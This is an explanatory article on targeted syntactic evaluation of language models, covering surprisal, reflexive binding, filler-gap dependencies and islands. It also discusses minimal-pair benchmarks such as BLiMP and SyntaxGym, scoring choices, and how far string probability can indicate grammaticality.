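# Targeted syntactic evaluation of language models: filler-gap dependencies and anaphora

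## Reflexives, filler-gap dependencies and language model probabilities

Targeted syntactic evaluation tests whether a language model has learned a rule of grammar. A researcher writes minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible, and checks which sentence the model gives the higher probability. If the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability across many pairs, that is evidence that the model has learned something like the rule. Much of the work on English concerns two rules. One governs reflexives, words like "himself" and "themselves", which have to take their reference from another phrase in the sentence. The other governs filler-gap dependencies, such as the link in "I know what the lion devoured" between "what" and the empty object position after "devoured". In 2018, studies using such tests found that models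 succeeded on filler-gap dependencies and failed on reflexives, and researchers have since tried to work out how much of that failure was due to the models and how much to the tests.

### Probability and surprisal

A language model, in the technical sense, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some context, it puts a number between 0 and 1 on every word it knows, and the numbers add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" gets 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens line up with whole words, so talking about words does little harm.)

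To get the probability of a longer string, multiply. Once "all" has joined the context the model makes a fresh prediction, and "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The general form is the chain rule, where the upright bar means "given":

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Products like this shrink quickly. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), *Speech and Language Processing*, has a worked case from a very simple model that counts word pairs in 9,332 queries to a restaurant information system. For "I want English food" the sum is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, which comes to 0.000031. (The 0.25 is the chance that a query starts with "I", and the 0.68 the chance that it stops after "food".)

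Logarithms make such numbers easier to handle. The surprisal of a word is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability in context, measured in bits:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

"All", at 0.44, has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, and "that", at 0.08, has 3.64. Every halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with one chance in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a string is the sum of its words' surprisals, so "all the" has 1.18 + 0.38 = 1.56 bits. The restaurant query has about 15 bits, and nearly 10 of those come from the step from "want" to "English". Word-level surprisals are useful because they show where a sentence is improbable, which the total does not. Surprisal also correlates with how hard people find a word to process, as Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) point out in *What do RNN Language Models Learn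 about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*

The restaurant model uses only the previous word, so it cannot connect "what" with a missing object four words later. The models in this literature can use words from further back. An LSTM processes a sentence word by word and keeps a fixed-size memory of the earlier words, while a transformer attends to those words directly. Experiments can test whether either design uses this longer context as English grammar requires, but first we need to know what the grammar requires.

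### The conditions on reflexives

A reflexive must agree in person, number and gender with its antecedent, the phrase it takes its reference from. "Mary criticized herself" is grammatical, but "Mary criticized ourselves" is not. A noun like "magician" has no gender, so "The magician made herself disappear" is grammatical and only presupposes that the magician is a woman, a point raised in an MIT lecture by Richards (2022). "Themselves" can also go with a singular noun when the speaker wants to leave gender open, as in "The suspect proved themselves to be a criminal".

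Agreement alone does not determine which noun a reflexive can refer to. Fong (2025), in *Introduction to Syntax*, finds the remaining conditions by proposing simple rules and testing them against counterexamples. One such rule requires only that the antecedent come earlier in the sentence. In "Faatu's mother supported herself", the reflexive can refer only to the mother, but this rule would also allow Faatu, whose name comes first.

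So position in the sentence's structure matters. Linguists draw that structure as a tree, with phrases nested inside larger phrases. A node in the tree c-commands its sister, which is the node with the same parent, and everything inside its sister. The whole subject "Faatu's mother" is the sister of the part that contains "supported herself", so it c-commands the reflexive. "Faatu" is inside the subject and c-commands nothing beyond "mother".

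C-command alone allows some ungrammatical sentences. In "Faatu believed that Ricardo supported herself", Faatu is the subject of the whole sentence and so c-commands "herself", but the sentence is bad. The antecedent also has to be local, which for most purposes means in the same clause. Fong's final version refines this to the smallest *finite* clause containing the reflexive, meaning one whose verb carries tense. This allows "Faatu believes herself to be a private person", where "herself" is the subject of the lower clause, because "to be" carries no tense. Principle A combines the two conditions by requiring a reflexive to have a c-commanding antecedent within its own local clause.

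The rule doesn't depend on word order, which is odd because a child can hear the order of words but has to work out the tree. Yet Richards tells the class that no known language lets a reflexive refer to just any earlier noun.

A sentence from Hu, Chen and Levy, in *A Closer Look at the Performance of Neural Language Models*, published in 2020, brings the conditions together: "The fathers said the women near the boys saw themselves." Its tree looks like this, with S for a sentence or clause, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase:

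```
S
├─ NP1  The fathers
└─ VP
   ├─ V  said
   └─ S
      ├─ NP2
      │  ├─ Det  the
      │  └─ N′
      │     ├─ N′  women
      │     └─ PP
      │        ├─ P  near
      │        └─ NP3  the boys
      └─ VP
         ├─ V  saw
         └─ NP  themselves
```

All three noun phrases are plural, so agreement doesn't rule any of them out. "The fathers" c-commands "themselves" because its sister, the large verb phrase beginning with "said", contains the reflexive. But "the fathers" is outside the lower S, the smallest clause containing the reflexive, so it doesn't meet the locality condition.

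"The boys" is in the lower clause and is the noun nearest to the reflexive, but it c-commands only its sister, the preposition "near". NP2, whose main noun is "women", meets both conditions because it is in the same clause as the reflexive and is the sister of the verb phrase "saw themselves". "Themselves" therefore refers to the women.

"The fathers said the woman near the boys saw themselves" is ungrammatical on the ordinary plural reading of "themselves", because the reflexive must refer to "the woman". Researchers call "the fathers" and "the boys" distractors, meaning nouns that match the reflexive but are in positions where the grammar does not let it refer to them. A model that relied on the nearest noun, or on any recent plural noun, would accept the sentence.

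Two other uses of these words complicate the analysis. In "The president himself signed my book", "himself" only adds emphasis. Richards distinguishes this use from a true reflexive by substitution. A noun phrase can replace a true reflexive, so "Susan told Stacy about herself" can become "Susan told Stacy about Mary", but replacing the emphatic "himself" with a name makes the sentence ungrammatical. Emphatic reflexives follow different structural rules, but, as Hu and colleagues note, both kinds are spelled the same in the raw text a model learns from. Principle A is also less reliable for reflexives in phrases headed by nouns like "picture". Many speakers accept "The picture of himself upset Larry", although "Larry" does not c-command "himself".

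### Fillers, gaps and islands

A filler is a displaced phrase, usually "what" or "who" in test sentences, and a gap is the empty position where the listener understands it. In "I know what the lion devoured ____ at sunrise", the filler is "what" and the blank marks the gap. The model's input has no such blank, so to learn this dependency the model has to generalize about material that is absent. The example uses "devour" because it requires an object, so a missing object indicates a gap. "Eat" can appear without an object, as in "I know that the lion ate yesterday", which is grammatical and has no gap. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) treats the filler-gap relation as common to a range of constructions, including direct questions as well as embedded clauses like these.

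Wilcox and colleagues list three properties of filler-gap dependencies. One is that they are flexible: the gap can appear in many positions, including subject ("I know who ____ showed the presentation to the visitors"), object ("I know what the businessman showed ____ to the visitors") and object of a preposition ("I know who the businessman showed the presentation to ____ yesterday").

The distance between a filler and its gap does not affect whether a sentence is grammatical. "I know what your friend gave ____ to Sam" stays grammatical if "your friend" is replaced with "your new friend from the south of France", or with a much longer subject. Human readers do slow down as the filler and the gap move apart, but this is an effect of processing.

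The last property is that one filler normally goes with one gap. "I know what ____ devoured a mouse" and "I know what the lion devoured ____" are grammatical, but "I know what ____ devoured ____ at sunrise" is not. A few constructions let one filler go with two gaps, the best known being the parasitic gap.

A gap can be far from its filler, but it cannot appear everywhere. In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross identified parts of a sentence from which a filler cannot be displaced, and named them islands. English has about a dozen kinds. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) gives a pair of examples: "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour ____" and "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured ____". The first is grammatical, with the gap two clauses down. The second is ungrammatical, even though its filler and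 gap are closer together, because the gap is inside "that devoured ____", a relative clause describing the lion, and relative clauses are islands.

The bad sentence has a coherent meaning. We can ask which thing is such that the guide saw the lion that devoured it, and Fong uses similar paraphrases to make this point about similar examples. But English does not allow a gap in that position. Nobody explains this to children, yet according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), experiments find them sensitive to some islands as early as age three. Islands have therefore become a standard example in arguments that children's input is too sparse to fix certain rules.

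### Grammaticality and acceptability

Linguists disagree about whether islands belong to the grammar. Some explain them by memory load or by how speakers package information. This disagreement makes sense only if a sentence can sound bad without breaking a rule. *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) distinguishes grammaticality, which is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of the language, from acceptability, which is how a speaker perceives it.

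A sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable to speakers, or acceptable but ungrammatical. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" breaks no rule, since it has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish" (cats that dogs chase love fish), but hardly anyone would accept it. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine but is ill-formed, because it begins by comparing two numbers of people and "I" supplies no second number. Most of the speakers who accepted the sentence in Leivada and Westergaard's work had found some meaning for it, for instance that people other than the speaker have been to Russia.

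Overload can also hide an error. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical and means that the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Without "admitted", "the nurse" has no verb, yet many people fail to notice.

Linguists can measure only acceptability, and they infer the rules of grammar largely from speakers' judgments. The labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" in a test set therefore rest on a theory, usually a well-supported one, of why people accept some sentences and reject others. Nobody disputes the labels for simple cases like "Faatu supported herself", but linguists disagree about the labels for some islands.

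### Mutual and one-way requirements

Reflexives and filler-gap dependencies both link two places in a sentence, but in different ways. A gap requires a filler, so "I know that the lion devoured yesterday" becomes ungrammatical at "yesterday", where it is clear that no object is coming. A filler also requires a gap, so "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" is ungrammatical too, but this is certain only at the full stop. At "the gazelle", the sentence could still continue grammatically, as in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with". Even so, readers stumble at "the gazelle" because "what" led them to expect a gap. Psycholinguists call this the filled-gap effect.

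Hu and colleagues point out that reflexives lack the symmetry of fillers and gaps. "Themselves" requires an antecedent, but no noun requires a later reflexive. After "The women near the boys saw", the sentence may continue with "a film", "the lion", "nothing" or thousands of other things. Subject-verb agreement, which earlier tests of this kind covered, is symmetric, since a plural subject creates the expectation of a plural verb.

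Reflexives are also uncommon. One of the models that Hu and colleagues tested was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, in which "themselves", "himself" and "herself" together occur about 31,000 times, or roughly once in 2,900 words. If a model gives "themselves" a probability of one in 1,000 after a proper antecedent and one in 8,000 after an improper one, the surprisals are about 10 and 13 bits. That three-bit difference is in the direction the grammar predicts, but the word is unlikely in both sentences, and anything else that shifts its probability by a few bits can hide the difference. Tests of reflexives can measure an effect only at the reflexive itself, whereas filler-gap tests can measure one both at an object that should be missing and at the word just after a gap.

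## How a targeted syntactic test is built and scored

Developers usually judge a language model by its perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text it has not seen before, with lower values being better. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal per word, in bits. A model that averages 6 bits per word has a perplexity of 2⁶, or 64, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 64 equally likely words each time.

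Perplexity is a poor measure of syntactic ability because it reflects everything that helps a model predict a word. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that most sentences are grammatically simple and that the next word is usually predictable from its neighbours, so a model can get a good perplexity mainly from common phrases and meaning. They cite a comparison in which a transformer had a somewhat better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of subject-verb agreement. Those cases are rare in running text, so the errors had little effect on perplexity.

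Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, looked for the same mismatch on a larger scale. They trained several kinds of models on between 1 and 42 million words of news and gave them 34 sets of syntactic tests. Excluding the transformers, which had both the worst and the best perplexities, they found no simple relationship between perplexity and syntactic score, especially among models trained on the same amount of text.

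### Subject-verb agreement as a test

The method began with subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. To choose "are" over "is", a model has to ignore the distractor "cabinet" (often called an "attractor" in work on agreement).

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, drew about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia sentences. They gave a language model the words before each verb and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. The model passed an item if the original form was more probable, so after "The keys to the cabinet" it passed if P(are) > P(is). To find out how much syntax the average item required, they also trained a network to predict the number of the verb from only the common nouns of each sentence,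 in order. It was wrong 4.2% of the time. Most sentences therefore don't test the agreement rule, so Linzen and colleagues sorted theirs by the number of distractors.

Linzen and colleagues' small LSTM language model had an overall error rate of 6.78%, compared with 0.83% for a similar network they had trained directly to predict the verb's number. On the sentences with the most distractors, the language model did worse than guessing. On sentences with a single distractor, its error rate was 32.6%, and a much larger LSTM from Google, with over a billion parameters, still had an error rate of 28.5%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn the dependency.

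Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion about a year and a half later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs only as language models, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. The models reliably predicted long-distance agreement, even in nonsense sentences where meaning could not help, and in Italian they did nearly as well as people.

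### Marvin and Linzen's sentence pairs

Hard examples are scarce in corpora, and the parsing software used to find them makes more mistakes as sentences get more complex, so Marvin and Linzen generated their own sentences from templates. The simplest template has a determiner, a subject and a verb, each filled from a short list of words ("the"; "author", "pilot" and so on; "laughs", "smiles" and so on). A program produces every combination and pairs each sentence with a copy that contains the error being tested, such as "The author laugh". Templates with two nouns cover all four combinations of singular and plural. Separate word lists for people and things keep out sentences like "The apple laughs".

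The test set had about 350,000 sentence pairs covering agreement, reflexives and negative polarity items, which are words like "ever" and "any" that normally need a negation. A model passed a pair if it gave the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the whole ungrammatical one.

Marvin and Linzen trained three models on 90 million words of Wikipedia. The first was a 5-gram model, which uses counts of short word sequences to predict each word from at most the previous four. The second was an LSTM. The third, the multi-task model, was an LSTM trained both to predict the next word and to label each word with a detailed grammatical category. The labeling task requires text annotated by linguists, so it gave the model explicit information about syntax.

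For comparison they recruited 100 people online and asked them which sentence of each pair was more acceptable. Everyone judged 76 pairs, including ten simple agreement items to catch people who had misunderstood the task, and Marvin and Linzen excluded the 16 who got more than one of these wrong. Some of the agreement results, in per cent correct:

| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | Multi-task | 5-gram | Humans |
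|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs/\*laugh | 94 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
| After "and", at a distance | The manager writes … every day and likes/\*like to watch television shows | 61 | 81 | 50 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/\*smile | 57 | 69 | 50 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile/\*smiles | 56 | 74 | 50 | 88 |
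| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/\*swim | 50 | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/\*loves swims | 84 | 89 | 50 | 78 |

In Marvin and Linzen's tests, the LSTM scored 94% on simple subject-verb agreement but 50% when an object relative clause separated the subject from the verb, where people still scored 85%. The LSTM did better than people on agreement inside the relative clause, where the verb is right next to its subject and the noun that could interfere is back at the start of the sentence. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the nearest noun misleads the model, while people confuse one subject with another.

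A model can score near 50% by following a consistent but wrong strategy, not only by guessing. In the supplementary materials to *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen split each score by whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural. For agreement across a subject relative clause, the LSTM was right 89% of the time when both nouns were singular and 100% when both were plural. With a singular subject and a plural distractor, as in "The author that likes the security guards laughs", it was right 5% of the time, and in the reverse case 30%. These four scores average 56%, but the pattern shows that the model was largely making the verb agree with the nearest noun.

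Accuracy also depended on the verb. Even in simple agreement, the LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but only 60% right with "swims", and Marvin and Linzen argue that a fully abstract rule would not depend on the verb like this. The three models ranked in the same order on perplexity (157.5 for the 5-gram model, 78.65 for the LSTM and 61.10 for the multi-task model) as on the syntactic scores, so this experiment alone is no evidence that the two measures can rank models differently.

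### Pairs that differ in more than grammar

The LSTM scored between 55% and 86% on reflexives and below chance (50%) on negative polarity items. The simple negative polarity items were pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". People chose the first sentence 98% of the time. The LSTM gave it the higher probability 40% of the time, the multi-task model 48%, and the 5-gram model 6%.

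Marvin and Linzen explain the result by saying that the 5-gram model was in effect comparing "no students" with "most students", and that "no students" is presumably the rarer phrase. A model that counts word sequences is unlikely to have learned the exact opposite of a rule of English. The two sentences were supposed to differ only in grammaticality, but their opening words also differ in frequency, and whole-sentence probability reflects both.

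This can hide real knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a model's surprisal is 4 bits higher for "No students" than for "Most students", but 3 bits lower for "ever" after "No students have" than after "Most students have". The model has learned something about "ever", yet the ungrammatical sentence's total surprisal is one bit lower. Something like this seems to have happened to the LSTM. When Marvin and Linzen plotted its probabilities word by word, the model appeared to separate the two sentences at "ever", but by too little to make up for the difference at the start.

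The same flaw can also inflate a model's score. The harder items paired "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" with "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". "Ever" is too far from either "no" for a 5-gram model to connect them, but the model scored 60%, apparently because "that the" is a more common sequence than "that no".

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) warns that studies with loosely matched pairs risk underestimating what models know about grammar. The 60% shows that such studies can also overestimate it. A simple baseline is a good check for this. The 5-gram model scored almost exactly 50% on the long-distance agreement items, which means local word counts did not reveal the answer. A baseline score far from 50% in either direction means the pairs contain some cue other than grammar.

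### BLiMP and SyntaxGym

Two larger collections of tests followed, and they differ in almost every design choice. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the template method to much more of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 12 categories, including agreement between a reflexive and its antecedent (2 sets), the structural conditions on reflexives (7), filler-gap dependencies (7) and islands (8). One filler-gap pair is "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find".

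For each set, a linguist wrote a template, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items labeled for grammar and meaning, compared with fewer than 200 items in Marvin and Linzen's vocabulary. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. The program sometimes produced odd sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but Warstadt and colleagues argue that the oddness affects both sentences in a pair equally.

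They then checked the labels by having 20 English speakers judge five pairs from each set. They kept a set only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, which removed two more sets. The majority judgment matched the label on 96.4% of pairs and individual judgments matched on 88.6%, so a model that scores in the high eighties overall matches the labels about as often as one person does. In the original tests, GPT-2, a transformer trained on roughly 8 billion words, scored 81.5%, an LSTM 69.8% and a 5-gram model 61.2%.

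SyntaxGym, which Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe in *SyntaxGym*, follows the habits of psycholinguistics. It began as a website where linguists could submit tests and engineers could submit models, and it opened with 33 test suites and 8 models. People write the test sentences by hand, and each test item is a small group of related sentences, called conditions. The author of a suite divides the sentences into regions and states in advance which surprisals should be lower than which. One item for agreement has four conditions, which make up two pairs:

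- The farmer near the clerks knows/\*know many people
- The farmers near the clerk know/\*knows many people

The critical region is the verb. A model passes the item only if "knows" has lower surprisal than "know" in the first pair and "know" has lower surprisal than "knows" in the second. A model that always prefers the singular verb therefore gets no credit, although it would get half if each pair counted separately.

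A set in BLiMP has 1,000 pairs, while Hu, Gauthier and colleagues report that suites of this kind typically have 20 to 30 items. Gauthier and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Templates can't easily produce constructions that depend on fine details of wording and world knowledge, but a score based on a small number of carefully written items is noisy.

### Choices in scoring

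Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences, as does BLiMP, while Linzen and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the verb forms. If two sentences are identical up to the critical word, only the words after it can make the two methods disagree. Warstadt and colleagues use the pair "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". Because "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is", a model could give the correct sentence a higher probability even if it gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats".

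They scored parts of BLiMP both by whole sentences and at the critical word, and got broadly similar results on average, with some large exceptions. Transformer-XL did much worse with whole sentences on agreement and on the structural conditions on reflexives, so the probabilities it gave to the irrelevant words at the end must often have reversed a correct preference at the critical word. GPT-2, by contrast, did better with whole sentences on the reflexive conditions.

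Scoring a single word or region works only if the sentence becomes ungrammatical exactly there. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* argues that some of SyntaxGym's filler-gap tests fail this condition because the sentence could still continue grammatically at the point of measurement. In the filled-gap effect, for example, higher surprisal at "the gazelle" in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" is evidence that the model predicted a gap there, but not that it detected an error. Whole-sentence scoring avoids the problem by including the full stop, which rules out any continuation.

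Tests also differ in whether they vary the target or the context. Linzen and colleagues fixed the context and varied the target ("The cat eats" against "The cat eat"), so the frequency of each target can affect the result. For example, Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model got only 79% on simple agreement because many of the subject-verb combinations never occurred in its training text, and in those cases it defaulted to the more common form of the verb. The alternative is to fix the target and vary the context, comparing the probability of "eats" after "The cat" with its probability after "The cats". The target's own frequency then cancels out.

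Hu, Chen and Levy chose this design for reflexives, which differ greatly in frequency. Its weakness is that the contexts contain different words, which may have their own associations with the target. To control for this, they rotated the nouns so that each appeared equally often in the position that licenses the reflexive and in the one that doesn't.

Templates give researchers more control over test sentences, but corpus sentences are more varied. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's templates often yield implausible sentences with little structural diversity. Researchers who automatically alter corpus sentences, however, have to make sure that the altered versions are ungrammatical. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, when they built agreement tests for 101 languages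 by changing words in sentences that linguists had already parsed. Plural marking on the verb is optional in Turkish, and when a plural subject came before its verb in their Turkish data, the verb was singular 84% of the time. A model that preferred the singular form would fail the item even though it was following ordinary Turkish usage. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured how consistently subjects and verbs agree in each language and dropped the conditions where agreement was too inconsistent to be a strict rule.

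Researchers can score a test by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, or by the size of the margin. Accuracy treats a difference of a hundredth of a bit the same as a difference of ten bits. Jumelet and colleagues also report the average difference in log probability between the two sentences, which measures how strongly a model prefers one over the other. They found that this margin shrinks when the model assigns the whole sentence a low probability. It also shrinks when the correct form of a word takes more tokens than the incorrect one, which is an effect of tokenization, not grammar. Margins are still useful when accuracy is close to 100%. The large models in the study's main comparison, all available by early 2025, scored between 96% and 99.5% on English agreement.

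Whether a score is good depends on the chance level. Guessing on a pair gives 50%. Hu, Chen and Levy compared the same reflexive in three conditions, two grammatical and one ungrammatical, and a model passed only if the reflexive was least probable in the ungrammatical one. A random ordering would put that condition lowest a third of the time, so chance is 33%. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) also uses sets of three, in which the correct case form of a noun must score higher than both wrong ones. The SyntaxGym item about the farmers requires two independent comparisons to come out right, so chance is 25%. A score of 50%, which is only chance on BLiMP's pairs, is therefore well above chance on SyntaxGym.

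The range of scores a model is likely to get by guessing also depends on the number of items. A model that guesses on 1,000 pairs will nearly always score between 47% and 53%. On 25 items with a chance level of 25%, it could easily score anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

### Which verbs should count

The researcher picks the words in all these tests. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was perfect on "is" and poor on "swims", so a different list of verbs would have produced a different score. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual method confuses whether the model can apply the agreement rule to any given verb with whether it would produce correct agreement if it wrote the sentence itself.

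They give each question its own score, using a list of 3,562 verbs in place of the handful in a template. (They kept only the verbs whose two forms were both single tokens for a given model, which left about 1,000 to 1,300.) The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one. The model-weighted score adds up the probability of all the correct forms and divides it by the total probability of all the forms, correct and incorrect:

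model-weighted score = Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

Their example has only two verbs, "be" and "exist", after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose the model gives "are" 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. A test using only "be" would give the model a perfect score. The equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model gets "be" right and "exist" wrong. The model-weighted score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the chance that the model would write a correct verb.

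The equally weighted and model-weighted scores differ when a model's accuracy on a verb depends on the probability it gives the verb, which turned out to be the usual case. On sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", the largest version of GPT-2 scored 89% with the original verbs, 65% with equal weights and 96% with model weights. Part of that gap may come from the test. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words to its left, and "the officer experience" could begin a noun phrase, as in "the officer experience is overwhelming", so the supposedly wrong form isn't always wrong. Newman and colleagues note that this can't happen when a clause separates the subject from the verb. On sentences with an object relative clause in between, the three scores were closer together, at 99%, 89% and 95%, though the equally weighted score was still the lowest.

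A short list of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. Newman and colleagues tested BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides, on "The senators that the skater ___ are young". The template tested only "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT scored two out of three because it wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But the verbs BERT gave the highest probability were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", all correctly singular.

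The choice of score depends on the claim. Weighting verbs by the model's own probabilities is appropriate for judging whether it will write grammatical sentences. A claim that the model has learned a general rule should be tested with the equally weighted score, because English agreement applies to rare verbs as much as to common ones. It is harder to do well on this score because it includes verbs that make little sense in the sentence, where the model may give both forms tiny probabilities. In one analysis of BERT, accuracy was over 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability and under 80% on the verbs in the bottom thousandth of a per cent.

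## What a difference in probability says about grammaticality

The tests described so far all assume that when two sentences differ only in that one is grammatical and the other is not, a model that has learned the rule should give the grammatical one a higher probability. This linking assumption lets researchers use probabilities, which they can measure, as evidence of grammatical knowledge, which they can't observe directly. It needs a defence because a language model learns which strings are likely, and plenty of grammatical strings are unlikely. Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that nobody had a reason to say. He predicted that if we ranked strings by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would appear throughout the list.

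A language model can assign a higher probability to an ungrammatical string than to a grammatical one. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) compares the ungrammatical "Snails died the old", which has a surprisal of about 49 bits in GPT-2, with the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", which has about 55. The ungrammatical string is therefore roughly 64 times as probable.

### Why no threshold works

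Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued in 2024 that if probability indicates grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the grammatical strings from the ungrammatical ones. But no such cut-off can exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all strings and gives each one a nonzero probability. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a million. At most a million strings can be that probable, or the total would exceed 1. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and all but at most a million of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

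A model could avoid this only by giving every ungrammatical string a probability of zero. That would make it useless on real text, which often contains mistakes.

The argument depends on very long sentences, but "Snails died the old" shows that thresholds also fail on short ones. They fail there because a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning, and people write about some things far more often than others.

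### Messages and forms

Jennifer Hu, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues turn this into a formal account in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In their account a writer has a message and puts it into words, usually correctly and sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is a message, g indicates whether the writer expressed it grammatically, and the sum is over every combination of the two. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. They also assume that errors are rare and occur at about the same rate, ε, for every message.

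For a grammatical string, nearly all the probability comes from the message it correctly expresses, so P(s) ≈ P(m). For an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away, P(s′) ≈ ε × A × P(m), where A is a roughly constant factor that is small when the writer could have made many other errors instead.

If ε is 1/100 and A is 1/40, an error adds log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits, to a sentence's surprisal. A common message might have a surprisal of 30 bits in its correct form and 42 with an error, and a rarer message 45 and 57. The difference within each pair is 12 bits, regardless of the message. However, the common message with an error (42 bits) is more probable than the rare message without one (45 bits).

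Matched pairs work for this reason, but only if the message really is matched. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A good model might well give the second more probability, since people say "he" far more often than "Cordelia". That would tell us nothing about whether the model knows that "herself" must agree. A controlled pair would be "He went to the store himself" and "He went to the store herself", where both strings most plausibly report the same errand and only the last word is wrong. (The two pronouns still differ in frequency.)

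Two sentences that differ by one word aren't necessarily a good match either. "The moon emerge" differs by one word from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People mostly talk about one moon, so it is much more likely to be a botched "The moon emerges" and should be compared with that sentence. Comparing it with "The moons emerge" makes GPT-2 appear to fail on agreement, because GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability.

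The account also implies that the size of the margin depends on how common an error is, which may have little to do with how bad it sounds. According to Futrell, GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty", a difference of 1.7 bits. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, note that people often make this error when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. A model that predicts text well should therefore not give it a very low probability. The reasoning fails if people make an error more often than they get the sentence right, which could happen with deeply nested sentences like the one about the patient, the nurse and the clinic.

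Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as expected if the message largely determines both, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences diverged in meaning. The difference in log probability between the two sentences also correlated with the difference between people's ratings of them.

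They then mixed all the English sentences together and measured how well probability separated the grammatical ones from the rest, using the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. Neither GPT-2 nor the much larger Llama 3 70B got above 0.75, though both were right on about 80% of matched pairs.

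### Is surprisal specific to grammar?

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that most studies of this kind include only one sort of violation. If the only bad sentences in an experiment are ungrammatical, high surprisal will correlate with ungrammaticality even if sentences that are bad in other ways would also produce it.

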